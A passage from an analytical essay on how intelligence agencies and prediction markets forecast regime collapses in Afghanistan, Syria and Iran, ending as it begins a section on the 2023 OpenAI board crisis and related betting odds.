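Estimates of how long the Afghan government would last didn't shrink steadily. The CIA's May estimate was more accurate than either June estimate. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in a memo that the government would continue to hold Kabul. Daily Sabah's account implies that the memo was written on 7 June, but OODA Loop dates it to July, when the mistake would have been worse.

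Taken literally, most of the US estimates were correct. Kabul fell by the end of the year, within two years and within 90 days. Only "as soon as six months" after the withdrawal was wrong, because the government collapsed before the last American troops had left. But most people will take "90 days" as roughly the expected date. If the military analysts meant that Kabul had an even chance of falling within 90 days, with the same risk every day, the chance that it would fall within three days was 1 − 0.5^(3/90), or about 2%.

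The agencies' defenders said the intelligence had allowed for a fast collapse. A congressional official told CBS News that this timeline had always been possible, "albeit at the far end of that range". That is a fair defence if the agencies gave the far end a realistic probability, but a range from a few months to two years was little help to anyone planning an evacuation. The New York Times' *Intelligence Warned of Afghan Military Collapse, Despite Biden’s Assurances* reported that by July many assessments cast doubt on whether any Afghan forces would resist seriously, but that the agencies still did not predict a collapse within weeks.

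Their better case rested on a conditional forecast. Political Wire (2021) quotes the same newspaper's finding that the agencies thought a cascading collapse could follow rapidly if the Taliban seized cities. By 12 August the Taliban had claimed at least nine provincial capitals within days, which met the condition, yet the new estimate was still 90 days. By then the agencies' main problem was that they updated too slowly, whereas in the spring they had mostly got the date wrong.

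Public statements were more optimistic than the intelligence. On 8 July Biden said a Taliban takeover was "not inevitable" and that he trusted the Afghan military, according to The Guardian's *Swift Taliban takeover proves US and UK analysis badly wrong* (2021). On 11 August his press secretary said Afghan forces had the equipment, numbers and training to fight back. By then, Trofimov recounts, the State Department had asked the embassy in Kabul to destroy sensitive documents. As with "Assad's days are numbered", officials may have made these statements to influence soldiers, so they are poor evidence of what officials believed.

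Forecasters outside government did no better. In July a group of superforecasters gave Kabul a 6% chance of falling before September, which resulted in a Brier score of 0.88. The crowd's final median on the Metaculus question *When will the Taliban take Kabul?* was 16 August, one day late, but it came in a week when the Taliban were taking one city after another.

### How one surrender led to the next

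SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for spending in Afghanistan, examined the collapse at Congress's request. Its report, *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), found that direct attacks and negotiated surrenders produced a "domino effect" from one district to another. According to Responsible Statecraft's (2022) summary of SIGAR's interim findings, Taliban commanders sent local elders to offer the district's police chief or army commander amnesty and payment. If he refused, he faced certain death, because neither the Americans nor Kabul would come to help.

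By the summer of 2021, the Taliban threat was believable. The United States had carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 but limited them after its 2020 agreement with the Taliban. In May 2021 it decided to withdraw the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft, so fewer aircraft could fly. Isolated units depended on those aircraft for supplies, and some complained that they lacked ammunition, food and water. Many soldiers had gone months without pay. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general quoted in The National Interest's *Inspector General Blames Trump’s Taliban Deal for Afghan Collapse*, said the withdrawal agreement had put average soldiers into "survival mode" and made them open to deals.

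Each surrender then made the next offer harder to refuse. It left neighbouring garrisons more isolated and freed Taliban fighters to attack them. If the Taliban let the men who surrendered go home, other commanders learned that the amnesty was real. News of each surrender spread almost at once, and the Taliban used it in their propaganda. A commander could want the government to win and still conclude that his own post was lost, as in the cascade models described earlier.

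The Taliban controlled 73 districts in April and 221 in July, according to the National Security Archive. Afghanistan has roughly 400. If the Taliban had kept adding about 49 a month, they would have held them all by early November, which fits an estimate of about 90 days. If their total had kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would have done so by early September. The second projection is more appropriate when each surrender makes others more likely, but it is easier to choose in hindsight, because many rebel advances start fast and then stall.

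Troop numbers poorly predicted how long the army would last. The security forces had 300,000 men on paper at the start of August, but some may not have existed, because the payroll system couldn't keep out fictitious names. *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan’s Security Forces* recommends that future assessments weigh morale more heavily. It also points out that Afghan forces fought fiercely in many areas, so an analyst who had watched only those battles might well have expected Kabul to hold.

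The watchdog's explanation is convincing but has limits. The Pentagon and the State Department denied the watchdog access to their staff, so it relied heavily on former officials, who had reason to blame someone else for the defeat. It was also explaining a collapse that had already happened, and most of the weaknesses it lists had existed for years without bringing the government down. The withdrawals of air support and contractors are better clues because they were recent and analysts could have seen their effects by June.

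The date of Kabul's fall may have depended on President Ashraf Ghani. The Taliban had assured the US negotiator that they wouldn't take the city by force if Ghani resigned to make way for a transitional government. German intelligence thought the Taliban had no interest in seizing Kabul yet, but warned that the departure of Afghan leaders could speed things up. Dominguez (2021) reports that Taliban fighters entered the city on 15 August, shortly after news that Ghani had left the country. German intelligence had therefore identified an event that might bring the date forward, but not how soon it would happen.

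Afghan history had precedents for both slow and sudden collapse. A Canadian general, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, recalled that many people forecast an immediate collapse when Soviet troops left in 1989, but the Afghan government lasted three years because the money kept coming. In 1842, however, Kabul had turned against the British overnight. The general added that Kabul seemed defensible in 2021 because government troops were falling back on it. The comparison with 1989 was reasonable as long as the government could still pay and supply its soldiers, and by the summer of 2021 it often couldn't.

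### From Aleppo to Damascus in eleven days

By 2024 the Syrian war had been in stalemate for more than four years, and Arab governments were restoring relations with Assad. Israeli policy assumed that his regime was stable and his army was recovering, according to Ynetnews' *Outcome of Syrian rebel offensive surprises the world*. On 27 November a coalition led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) attacked from its enclave in the north-west. Assad flew out of Damascus on 8 December.

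| Date in 2024 | What happened | What forecasters thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27–29 November | Rebels take most of Aleppo | Polymarket: chance that Assad loses office by the end of the year rises from 3.5% to 4.8% |
| 30 November | Rebels make further large gains | Polymarket: 34% |
| 2–4 December | Rebels advance towards Hama | US officials: Assad's fall is unlikely |
| 5 December | Hama falls | US officials: his fall is "no longer impossible", but there is no "immediate danger" |
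| 6 December | Government loses Daraa | Metaculus: 30% chance that he is gone by the end of the year |
| 7 December | Homs falls | US official: regime probably finished "by next weekend" |
| 8 December | Assad flees | |

Almost no one foresaw the collapse of Assad's government, including the rebels who caused it. Alexander Bick, a former Syria director at the US National Security Council, writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Why Assad's fall took the world by surprise* that HTS commanders reportedly didn't expect to advance so far. They didn't realise they could keep moving south until resistance collapsed in Aleppo. Even an intelligence agency that had the rebels' full plan would therefore have underestimated their advance. Bick admits that he too had assumed the war would end in Assad's favour.

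On 5 December, Lister argued in *Why Assad's regime is collapsing so quickly* (2024) that the collapse shouldn't have been entirely a surprise. The regime's weaknesses were visible. Chatham House's *What next for Syria, Assad and HTS?* (2024) describes a ruined economy, rampant corruption and demoralised conscripts. Russia had moved fighters to Ukraine, and Israel had just devastated Hezbollah, whose fighters had helped save Assad in 2013. These facts justified a higher probability of collapse in some future year, but gave little reason to expect one in the first week of December.

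### Betting on the fall

The Polymarket prices come from *Betting on Assad's Fall*, Wolinsky's account of his own bet that Assad would lose power. On 29 November, when rebels held most of Aleppo, he found that the price had barely changed and thought it should be 20 to 30 cents. He posted the idea publicly that day, before the price jumped, so it counts as a real forecast. He also admits he was lucky, and traders who lose such bets rarely write articles about them.

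The rise from 3.5% to 4.8% multiplied the odds that Assad would fall by the end of the year by only 1.4. That seems much too little for the loss of Syria's second city. Assad and his father had built a regime meant to hold the big cities, and his troops had spent four years recapturing eastern Aleppo. By the following afternoon, after more rebel gains, the odds were 14 times what they had been before the city fell. The market was slow by only about a day. Wolinsky says that it was harder to trade when the price was low, and a few inattentive traders may have been enough to keep it there. The contract later attracted 3,493 traders and about $10 million, according to Polymarket.

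On 2 December a Good Judgment Open user posted the question *When will Bashar Al-Assad flee Syria or cease to be its president?* (rjfmgy, 2024), with four periods to choose from. It closed in the early hours of 8 December, UTC, as the regime's last defences were collapsing. By then 64 people had made 211 forecasts, and the crowd gave an 80% chance that Assad would go before 2 April 2025 and a 12% chance that he would last at least until December 2025. Its Brier score for the first period was an excellent 0.04. But the 80% is another closing value, so it doesn't show whether the crowd started at 20% or 60%, or how it reacted to the loss of Hama. It was also a little low for the last day. Wolinsky saw Polymarket go above 90% within hours, on a contract with a much earlier deadline.

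The Metaculus forecast is more useful because the question was open for only a day. In Metaculus' *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024?* (2024), 29 people gave Assad a 70% chance of lasting until the end of the month, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 50% to 82%. He fell two days later, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.49. With so few forecasters, this is weak evidence about crowds in general, but the implied 30% chance that he would fall is close to Polymarket's 34% on 30 November, before Assad had also lost Hama.

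### Why officials updated slowly

Governments revised their forecasts more slowly than bettors did. Haboush (2024) reports in *The US sits quietly as fate of Syria’s al-Assad hangs* that early in the week US officials thought Assad's fall was unlikely, but by Thursday 5 December they thought it was "no longer impossible". The same day, a US official quoted in Axios' *Israeli intelligence sees growing chance Assad's forces collapse in Syria* (2024) said that Syrian forces were "not really fighting" but that the regime wasn't in immediate danger.

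Both statements could have been true. During the Wagner mutiny, Russian soldiers let a column pass and the regime survived. Assad's forces had also fled from eastern Aleppo in 2012, Raqqa in 2013 and Idlib in 2015, and he had not lost the war. In *Assad regime in Syria may fall in days, US increasingly believes*, Marquardt, Lillis and Bertrand quoted a source who said that the areas the rebels had taken were never regime strongholds, and that the question was whether troops would stand and fight at Damascus. An analyst quoted in Prospect after Hama fell expected the rebels to meet more organised opponents on the way to Damascus. In 2012 the regime had survived because its most loyal units held.

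The loss of Hama was much stronger evidence that Assad would fall than the loss of Aleppo. Surprise could explain the rout in Aleppo, but Assad then had about five days to bring up his best troops and call for help, and his army still failed to hold the next big city. Prigozhin's march on Moscow in 2023 lasted only a day, too short to show whether Russian units would have kept standing aside once the Kremlin had time to organise. Prigozhin also wanted two men dismissed, whereas HTS wanted to overthrow the regime and had little reason to stop halfway.

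Forecasters also could not be sure whether outside help would save Assad. Russia had rescued him in September 2015, four weeks after Good Judgment Open posted the question *Will Bashar al-Assad cease to be President of Syria* (2015). Someone who forecast his fall from his battlefield losses that summer would have been wrong. In December 2024, Chatham House reported that Iran had sent Iraqi militiamen and that Russia had deployed mercenaries. It judged a ceasefire most likely, since Russia, Iran and Turkey all had reasons to want one. Its analysis was published on 6 December, the day after Hama fell, but was already partly out of date because it treated the battle for the city as still to come.

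As in Afghanistan, some Syrian commanders left under local arrangements. Rebel sources told Reuters that senior officers in the southern city of Daraa had secured safe passage to Damascus, according to DW (2024). The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, December 7, 2024* (2024) reports that commanders in Homs flew out by helicopter while their troops retreated towards the coast. Soldiers elsewhere could see that holding out would probably mean fighting alone.

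US officials' forecasts caught up with events in the regime's last two days. On 6 December, officials told Al-Monitor that Homs could fall within days, and one had "moderate confidence" that it might fall that night (*US sees increasing possibility that Syria's Assad falls*, 2024). It fell the next day. Another forecast came from an official who expected the regime to be finished "by next weekend". DePetris, in *America is not prepared for Syria after Assad*, notes that Assad's rule ended less than eight hours later and concludes that Washington gave him too much credit. That criticism is harsh, because the forecast was off by only days, which made little difference to judging whether the regime would survive.

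Officials then disagreed about whether the collapse had surprised them. At the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2024) on 8 December, the official said analysts had considered the regime "very brittle" and that he wouldn't use the word "surprised". The next day the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said everybody had expected much stiffer resistance (ABC News, *World 'surprised' by how quickly Assad's Syria collapsed, Austin says*, 2024). Austin's account fits better with what officials had told reporters during the week. The official on the call was also crediting US policy with Assad's defeat, which would have been awkward while admitting that nobody saw it coming.

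### Had Assad's survival made forecasters complacent?

Observers had wrongly predicted Assad's fall for years, and some may have become too reluctant to predict it again. After Aleppo fell, Ian Bremmer said in GZERO Media's *Syrian rebel forces take Aleppo* that Assad was "not likely to be out right now", recalling that he had survived Obama's call for him to go. On 7 December, with rebels claiming to encircle the capital, *Is the 'writing on the wall' for Syria's Assad?* (Clark and Iskandarani, 2024) listed failed predictions from 2011 and 2012 as a reason for caution, but also quoted a Syria specialist who thought Assad was finished. According to Bick, officials more broadly had gone from being too sure that Assad would fall to being too sure that he had won.

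But a forecaster who remembers those failures should start with a low probability, which can look like stubbornness. Suppose, for illustration, that the fall of Aleppo was ten times as likely if Assad was about to lose power as if he wasn't. Someone who began at 3.5% should then move to 27%, while someone who began at 20% should move to 71%. Both have reacted equally strongly to the news, but the first started lower because Assad had already survived for 13 years. To show that past failures made people discount the evidence, a researcher would have to show that they reacted less to the loss of Aleppo than they would have to a similar defeat in another country.

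Bremmer's remark fits the theory best. Assad's survival in 2011 was a weak reason to expect him to survive in 2024, when his allies were far less able to help, as Bremmer knew. Polymarket's odds barely moved on 29 November, which also fits the theory, but that lasted only about a day. The theory can't explain why HTS underestimated its own chances, or why US agencies, which had predicted an eventual Taliban victory all along, were slow to see how soon Kabul would fall. It probably applies to some commentators, but most of the surprise arose because neither the soldiers nor the people watching them knew how many others would fight.

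US intelligence agencies overestimated how long the Afghan government would last in 2021, and in February 2022 they wrongly expected Ukraine to fall to Russia within days. Later that year, Marquardt and colleagues report, the agencies began reviewing how they assess a foreign army's will to fight. An analyst who concluded from the fall of Kabul that every weak army would collapse would have been even more wrong about Ukraine.

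## Iran in 1978–79 and in 2026: two intelligence judgments that the regime would last

US intelligence agencies have twice judged that an Iranian regime in crisis would last. In the late summer of 1978 they thought the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was secure, but by the following February a revolution had ended his monarchy. In February 2026 they thought the Islamic Republic, which replaced him, would survive an American attack, and in early December it was still in power. Forecasts of survival are usually right, so the second one doesn't prove that the agencies had improved.

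### Confidence in the Shah

Opposition to the Shah grew from minor unrest in 1977 to major riots and oilfield strikes in the autumn of 1978. The table lists what US agencies thought of his chances of staying in power. The first entry comes from *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (Byrne, 2019). The August 1978 and Defense Intelligence Agency entries come from *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran* (Lim). The rest come from *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979), a review the CIA commissioned of its own failure.

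| Date | Agency | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 1977 | State Department | "Relatively clear sailing" until at least the mid-1980s |
| November 1977 | CIA | The Shah has "an excellent chance to rule into the next decade" |
| August 1978 | CIA | Iran is "not in a revolutionary or even 'prerevolutionary' situation" |
| September 1978 | Defense Intelligence Agency | The Shah is likely "to remain actively in power over the next ten years" |
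| Late September 1978 | State Department, in a draft | He is in no immediate danger, but may not survive the next 18 to 24 months |
| 9 November 1978 | CIA | By delaying, he has greatly reduced his chance of saving the dynasty's powers |

The Shah left Iran in mid-January 1979, less than four months into the Defense Intelligence Agency's ten years.

Henry Precht, who ran the State Department's Iran desk, was less confident and gave British officials a gloomy forecast in October 1978. Byrne reports that the British, and even Precht's own superiors, thought he was badly wrong. In one draft of a joint estimate, the agencies allowed that the dynasty might fall within months unless the Shah made major concessions. In a September draft, the State Department also rightly doubted that the regime would last, but it gave too distant a date, and officials shelved the draft. On 11 November President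 Carter complained in writing about the quality of the intelligence he was getting, according to *Policy Perception and Misperception*.

### Evidence that could only come too late

The review's main author was Robert Jervis, a political scientist consulting for the CIA. He and John Devlin found that the analysts' confidence depended on two beliefs: that the Shah's opponents wouldn't stay united, and that he would order a crackdown if the unrest grew dangerous enough. Both were plausible, but almost nothing could disprove either one before the regime was already in deep trouble. Opponents who were united one day might split the next, and if the Shah held back from one demonstration, he might still crush another.

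The belief that the Shah would use force did particular harm because it made the lack of a full crackdown, which was a warning sign, look reassuring. Analysts reasoned that he would crack down if he were in danger, so the lack of a full crackdown suggested that he wasn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 20% chance that the unrest threatens the regime. The analyst is sure the Shah is willing to use massive force, and thinks there is a 90% chance that he would have cracked down by now if the threat were real. The lack of a crackdown then cuts the analyst's estimate to about 2%. If the analyst instead sees a 50% chance that the Shah would never use massive force, the estimate falls only to 12%, so most of the drop to 2% comes from the assumption that he was willing to use it.

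Analysts could have examined that assumption. The Shah had vacillated throughout 1978 and said that his commitment to liberalisation ruled out extensive repression. The United States was urging him to use as little force as possible. Yet the CIA's assessment centre produced no paper on whether he would crack down, and none that focused on whether anyone could overthrow him.

The two beliefs also conflicted. Repression would probably unite the opposition, and the longer the Shah waited for a split, the harder repression would become. Analysts accepted that moderate clerics might make a deal with the government, although several reports from Iran indicated that the clerics couldn't risk one that the exiled Ayatollah Khomeini would denounce. The CIA passed these reports on without explaining how a deal would still be possible.

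The agency's daily bulletin made such problems harder to notice. In mid-September several items implied that the Shah would fail to win over the moderates, but readers saw them one at a time. Suppose each of ten independent reports is 1.3 times as likely if the Shah is in serious trouble as if he isn't. One report raises a 5% estimate of trouble only to 6%, but all ten raise it to 42%. Devlin and Jervis recommended that analysts make explicit predictions, so that they would notice events they would have ruled out a year earlier.

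The CIA was also short of information. Lim counts only four full-time Iran specialists at its assessment centre, and US officials had little contact with Iranians outside the elite. This made it hard for them to detect the hidden discontent that Kuran's model describes.

Devlin and Jervis were fairly lenient in their review. They accepted that analysts could hardly have recognised the danger much before September, and were not surprised that it took them until November. Internal reviewers may go easy on colleagues, but Devlin and Jervis also gave a good reason to be cautious about praising the people who were right. Most of those people had thought the Shah weak for years, and Devlin and Jervis suspected that they had wrongly predicted his fall before.

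### How the army's loyalty broke

The CIA's analysts had largely been right about the army. It stayed loyal and willing to carry out the Shah's orders against protesters until very late in 1978, and began to waver only when he seemed close to quitting. In September, the CIA's bulletin mentioned morale problems in the forces but generally stressed their ability to cope, according to a congressional report's footnotes, which the Center for Israel Education has reproduced. An analyst waiting for defections that autumn would therefore have seen a cohesive army and concluded that the Shah was safe.

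When the Shah left, he put a civilian prime minister, Shapour Bakhtiar, in charge, but the generals had sworn loyalty to the Shah. On 27 January Khomeini sent a secret message from France offering to calm the country if Carter would use his influence on the Iranian military to clear the way for a takeover, according to the BBC's *Two Weeks in January*. Khomeini returned to Iran on 1 February.

On the night of 9 February, air force technicians at a base in Tehran mutinied in support of Khomeini. The Imperial Guard failed to put them down, and civilians took weapons from captured armouries and joined the fighting. On 11 February the senior commanders declared the armed forces neutral and ordered their men back to barracks. Bakhtiar's government fell the same day.

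Bakhtiar needed soldiers who would fight for him, so their neutrality was enough to bring him down, much as inaction later defeated the plotters in Moscow. But the mutiny came more than three weeks after the Shah had left, and a forecaster who waited for it before predicting the end of the monarchy would have had about two days' warning.

### The forecast of February 2026

The National Intelligence Council, which combines the analysis of all 18 US intelligence agencies, finished its assessment about a week before the war. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) reported the conclusions, citing two anonymous sources. The council judged that neither limited airstrikes nor a longer, larger campaign was likely to bring a new government to power, even if the attackers killed Iran's leaders. It found no opposition group strong or united enough to take over, and it expected the establishment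 to try to preserve continuity if the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, died.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and a strike killed Khamenei. The president, the head of the judiciary and a member of the Guardian Council (a clerical oversight body) took over his duties. The regime was still in power on 8 March, when leading clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him.

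This intelligence leak came early enough to count as a forecast, without the suspicion that leaks after the event deserve. The New Arab's *US intelligence report doubts even 'large-scale war' could topple Iran’s leadership* (2026) relayed the Washington Post's account on 7 March, the day before the clerics chose Mojtaba, when nobody yet knew whether the regime would last the month. The published accounts give no probability or deadline, so nobody can score the assessment precisely.

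Later reports agreed with this judgment. In the first days of the war, three US officials said the government was far from likely to fall in the near term, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). After nearly two weeks of strikes, sources told Reuters of "consistent analysis that the regime is not in danger" of collapse, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US intelligence report suggests Iranian regime is not at risk*. Israeli officials doubted the strikes would bring the government down, but warned that this could change.

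By mid-March US agencies expected a weaker but more hardline regime, with greater control by the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic system. In a Washington Post article excerpted in Outside the Beltway's *Iranian Regime Consolidating, Cracking Down*, a person familiar with the intelligence said that President Trump had heard this before he ordered the attack: "It wasn't just predictable. It was predicted." That person clearly wanted to clear the analysts of blame. But the article appeared during the war, when the forecast that the regime would remain could still have proved wrong too.

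### What the lack of defections showed

The 2026 crisis was an attack from outside, with few or no reported defections. It tests how well analysts judge whether an elite will hold together, but not how they respond when a general or minister changes sides.

The absence of defections was still central to their reasoning. One US agency had reported before the war that no Revolutionary Guards defected in January, when the security forces brutally put down mass protests. Three sources told Reuters that any successful revolution would probably require defections first. On 3 March, the conflict-monitoring group ACLED similarly wrote in *What will happen to the Iranian regime?* (2026) that without a cohesive armed opposition or a ground invasion, regime change would depend on large-scale defections. ACLED saw little concrete evidence of any, but thought prolonged pressure might encourage them.

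There is reason to doubt this test, because the army had also looked solid in 1978, a few months before the regime fell. Potential defectors also have fewer places to go when the attack comes from outside. A Syrian officer in 2012 could join a rebel army, but an Iranian officer in March 2026 had no comparable force to join and might not have wanted to side with the countries bombing him. Defections may also have been hard to see, since the authorities had imposed a near-total internet blackout and a Western security source described Iran's surviving leaders as confused, paranoid and struggling to communicate with one another.

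For example, suppose an analyst gives the regime a 20% chance of falling by the summer. He thinks the chance of seeing no defections in the first two weeks is 60% if the regime is going to fall and 95% if it isn't. Two weeks without defections should then lower his estimate only to about 14%.

Analysts in 2026 had better evidence because they had just watched Iran's security forces shoot protesters on a large scale in January without breaking ranks. In 1978 analysts had not seen the Shah use massive force but assumed that he would. Jonathan Panikoff, a former senior US intelligence official, told Reuters that a popular uprising after the strikes would depend on whether the rank and file stood aside or joined it. That was still uncertain, but the January crackdown suggested that they would do neither.

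### Betting on the regime's fall

Prediction markets gave the regime a much higher chance of falling than officials seemed to. Arab News' *How long can Iran’s regime fight on?* (2026) gives Polymarket's prices for 28 February and 8 June. It dates the longer contract to the end of 2027, but this was probably the contract on a fall before 2027. The mid-March prices come from Polyguana's *Will the Iranian regime fall by June 30?* and Polyguana's *Will the Iranian regime fall before 2027?*, and the May price from Polymarket's *Will the Iranian regime fall before 2027?*

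| Date in 2026 | Falls by 30 June | Brier score | Falls before 2027 | Brier score if it survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 February | 41% | 0.17 | 55% | 0.30 |
| Mid-March | 30% | 0.09 | 38% | 0.14 |
| Mid-May | – | – | 17% | 0.03 |
| 8 June | 1% | 0.00 | 13% | 0.02 |

In early March, two prediction markets cited in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* column put the chance of the strikes toppling the regime at somewhat under one half. By 17 August, Orrery's contract *Will the Iranian regime fall by September 30?* was priced at 2%. The regime was still in power when the deadline passed.

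Prices on contracts like these should fall as time runs out, even without new information. If the 55% on 28 February reflected a constant daily risk, the price would have dropped to about 42% by 8 June just because a third of the contract's time had passed. It dropped to 13%, so traders had also decided that the regime was safer than they had thought. By then they had seen the succession, the crackdown and more than three months without a collapse.

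It is only weak evidence of overreaction that the early prices look too high in hindsight, because a 41% chance of the regime falling still meant it would probably survive. The markets and the intelligence agencies may also have disagreed less than it seems. The agencies officially use "unlikely" for probabilities from 20% to 45%, so an analyst could have agreed with the 41% price for June and still called the regime's fall unlikely. Only the 55% price for the whole year clearly conflicts with the council's view, and the price a week later might not have.

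In mid-January, during the protests, Polymarket traders gave Khamenei an 18% chance of losing his position by the end of the month, 29% by the end of March and 45% by the end of June, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Active Betting on Iran Regime Change on Polymarket* (2026). He was dead by the end of February, so those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.03, 0.50 and 0.30. Traders underrated the danger to Khamenei in January and may have overrated the danger to the regime after his death.

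Polymarket's rules treated those two questions separately. The regime counted as fallen only if its core structures, such as the supreme leader's office and the Guards under clerical authority, dissolved, stopped functioning or were replaced by something fundamentally different. Neither a new supreme leader nor a coup from within the system counted.

### The regime in December 2026

Mojtaba Khamenei was injured in the strike that killed his father and had not appeared in public by early December. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in July, in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, that he hadn't even sent a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported in *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making decisions together, and that it was unclear how much power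 Mojtaba had.

By December Mojtaba seemed to have more power. Azizi (2026), an analyst at the International Crisis Group, writes in *Tehran Games* that Mojtaba is consolidating power through loyal hardliners. In August Mojtaba gave the country's top security post to Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Guards in the 1980s. On 30 November Rezaei insisted that the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, would stay closed until Washington met Iran's conditions, including an end to its naval blockade of Iranian ports.

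This fits the council's forecast well, and also the CIA's pre-war view that hardliners from the Guards or the clergy could replace Khamenei. The CIA's view was fairly safe, since few plausible successors came from outside those two groups. Bettors tried to name the successor, and in early March slightly favoured another hardline cleric, Alireza Arafi.

How well the forecast fits the outcome also depends on what counts as the same regime. The Islamic Republic's institutions are still in place and members of its old elite still run them, so the regime has survived in a changed form, which is what most people who forecast its survival seem to have meant. But if the Guards now hold most of the power and the supreme leader communicates only in writing or through deputies, one could argue that a different group is ruling through the old institutions. In March, a European official expected a "rump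 IRGC regime", meaning the remains of the Islamic Republic under the Guards.

The Iranian regime's longer-term prospects are still in dispute. In August, the Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) attributed the leaders' endurance to their experience of the Iran-Iraq War but argued that time was not on their side. Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported in September that US agencies thought Tehran better understood its own military strengths and the limits of American pressure. In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Between Israel and US elections* still treated the regime's survival as an open question. If the regime falls in 2027, the February forecast will still have been right about the months after the strikes, but its lack of a time frame will look more like a weakness.

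### Why "it will survive" is usually right

A forecaster can build an impressive record by giving the same answer every time. Astral Codex Ten discusses Staten Island Chuck, a groundhog who supposedly predicts how long winter will last and has an accuracy of 85%. By one count, he has predicted an early spring 25 times out of 31. If early springs are common on Staten Island, he can do well without knowing anything about the weather.

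Forecasts of regime survival have the same problem. Suppose three of 100 regimes will fall in a given year. One analyst gives every regime a 3% chance of falling. Another studies them closely and gives ten of them a 20% chance and the other 90 a 1% chance. Two of the three regimes that fall are among his ten, so his forecasts would be very useful to a government. But neither analyst gives any regime more than a 50% chance of falling, so both are right 97% of the time if one counts only which outcome they thought more likely. Their average Brier scores are also close, at 0.029 for the first and 0.026 for the second. One has to compare the second analyst with someone who knows only the base rate to see his skill.

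In March 2026 Iran's regime was in more danger than an average regime in an average year, so 3% would have been far too low. But bombing has rarely toppled a government without a strong rebel force on the ground. Saddam Hussein survived the 1991 Gulf War. Slobodan Milošević survived eleven weeks of NATO bombing in 1999, though he lost power the next year. Gaddafi fell in 2011, but a rebel army was also fighting him. These cases are too few for a proper base rate, but they suggest that an analyst who knew little about Iran could have reached the council's conclusion.

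### Had the agencies improved?

The two outcomes alone don't show whether the forecasting improved, because an agency that always predicted survival would have been wrong in 1978 and right in 2026.

However, US agencies don't always predict that a regime will survive, as their forecasts for Afghanistan and Ukraine showed. The 2026 forecast therefore reflected a judgment about Iran, even if survival was the easier outcome to predict correctly.

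The reasoning is better evidence of improvement than the result. In 1978 nobody at the CIA's assessment centre wrote a paper focused on whether the regime could fall. In 2026 the council addressed that question directly and considered a short campaign, a long one and the death of the leader. It also asked who would take over, whereas analysts in 1978 had assumed that the opposition would split. Suzanne Maloney, an Iran scholar at the Brookings Institution, told the Washington Post that the council's work sounded like a deeply informed assessment of Iran's institutions.

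But the question of whether the regime would survive was also much easier to think of in 2026, because the president was considering an attack and officials wanted to know whether it would bring down the government. In 1978, Iranian politics was a low priority, and almost no one believed that unarmed crowds could overthrow a powerful king. A fairer comparison would be with a regime that US officials rely on today and that nobody has asked the council to examine.

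The 2026 forecast may also have relied on a belief that the Guards would obey orders to fire, and analysts might have learned that this was wrong only when units refused. Their predecessors likewise learned too late that the Shah wouldn't order a massive crackdown. The Guards' conduct in January made the 2026 belief more reasonable than the 1978 one, but analysts couldn't tell from it what the Guards would do after months of blockade and unpaid wages.

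Devlin and Jervis pointed out that the CIA rarely studied its false alarms or its successes. It held reviews mainly after failing to foresee something bad, which could give the impression that complacency was its usual mistake. They wanted to know how often the agency had expected a government to fall and seen it survive. They also wanted to compare correct forecasts with wrong ones to learn whether better methods or luck explained the correct ones. The council's forecast about Iran would be a good case to include in that comparison.

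## Revolts and government shocks at AI companies, 2023–2026

Prediction markets recorded how people expected some leadership crises at AI companies to end. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Traders gave him a 10% chance of returning, and two days later he had a deal to return. In 2026 the US government acted twice against Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Traders soon decided that the first action had done little harm, and the second ended sooner than most of them had expected a week earlier.

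### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 a non-profit board still controlled it. On Friday 17 November four of the six board members dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In the board's announcement (OpenAI, 2023), they wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and predicted "a seamless transition".

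The board had also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit within hours (Fortune, 2023), and three senior researchers left too. By Saturday Altman was discussing a return, and major investors were pressing the board to reverse its decision.

Murati, the board's interim chief, was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman, according to *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023). On Sunday the board replaced her with Shear. A few hours later Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

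On Monday OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. More than 500 of about 700 had signed by late morning, and the final count was 745 of 770. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, according to CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023).

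### The odds of Altman's return

On the day after the dismissal, users of Manifold, a site for betting with play money, favoured Murati as the next permanent chief executive and thought Altman probably wouldn't return within a year. Real-money prices survive from Sunday night onwards. The Polymarket figures below come from CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) and CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023). The rest come from Kalshi, a rival prediction market, which published them in Kalshi's *But can they predict which board members will survive the coming purge?*

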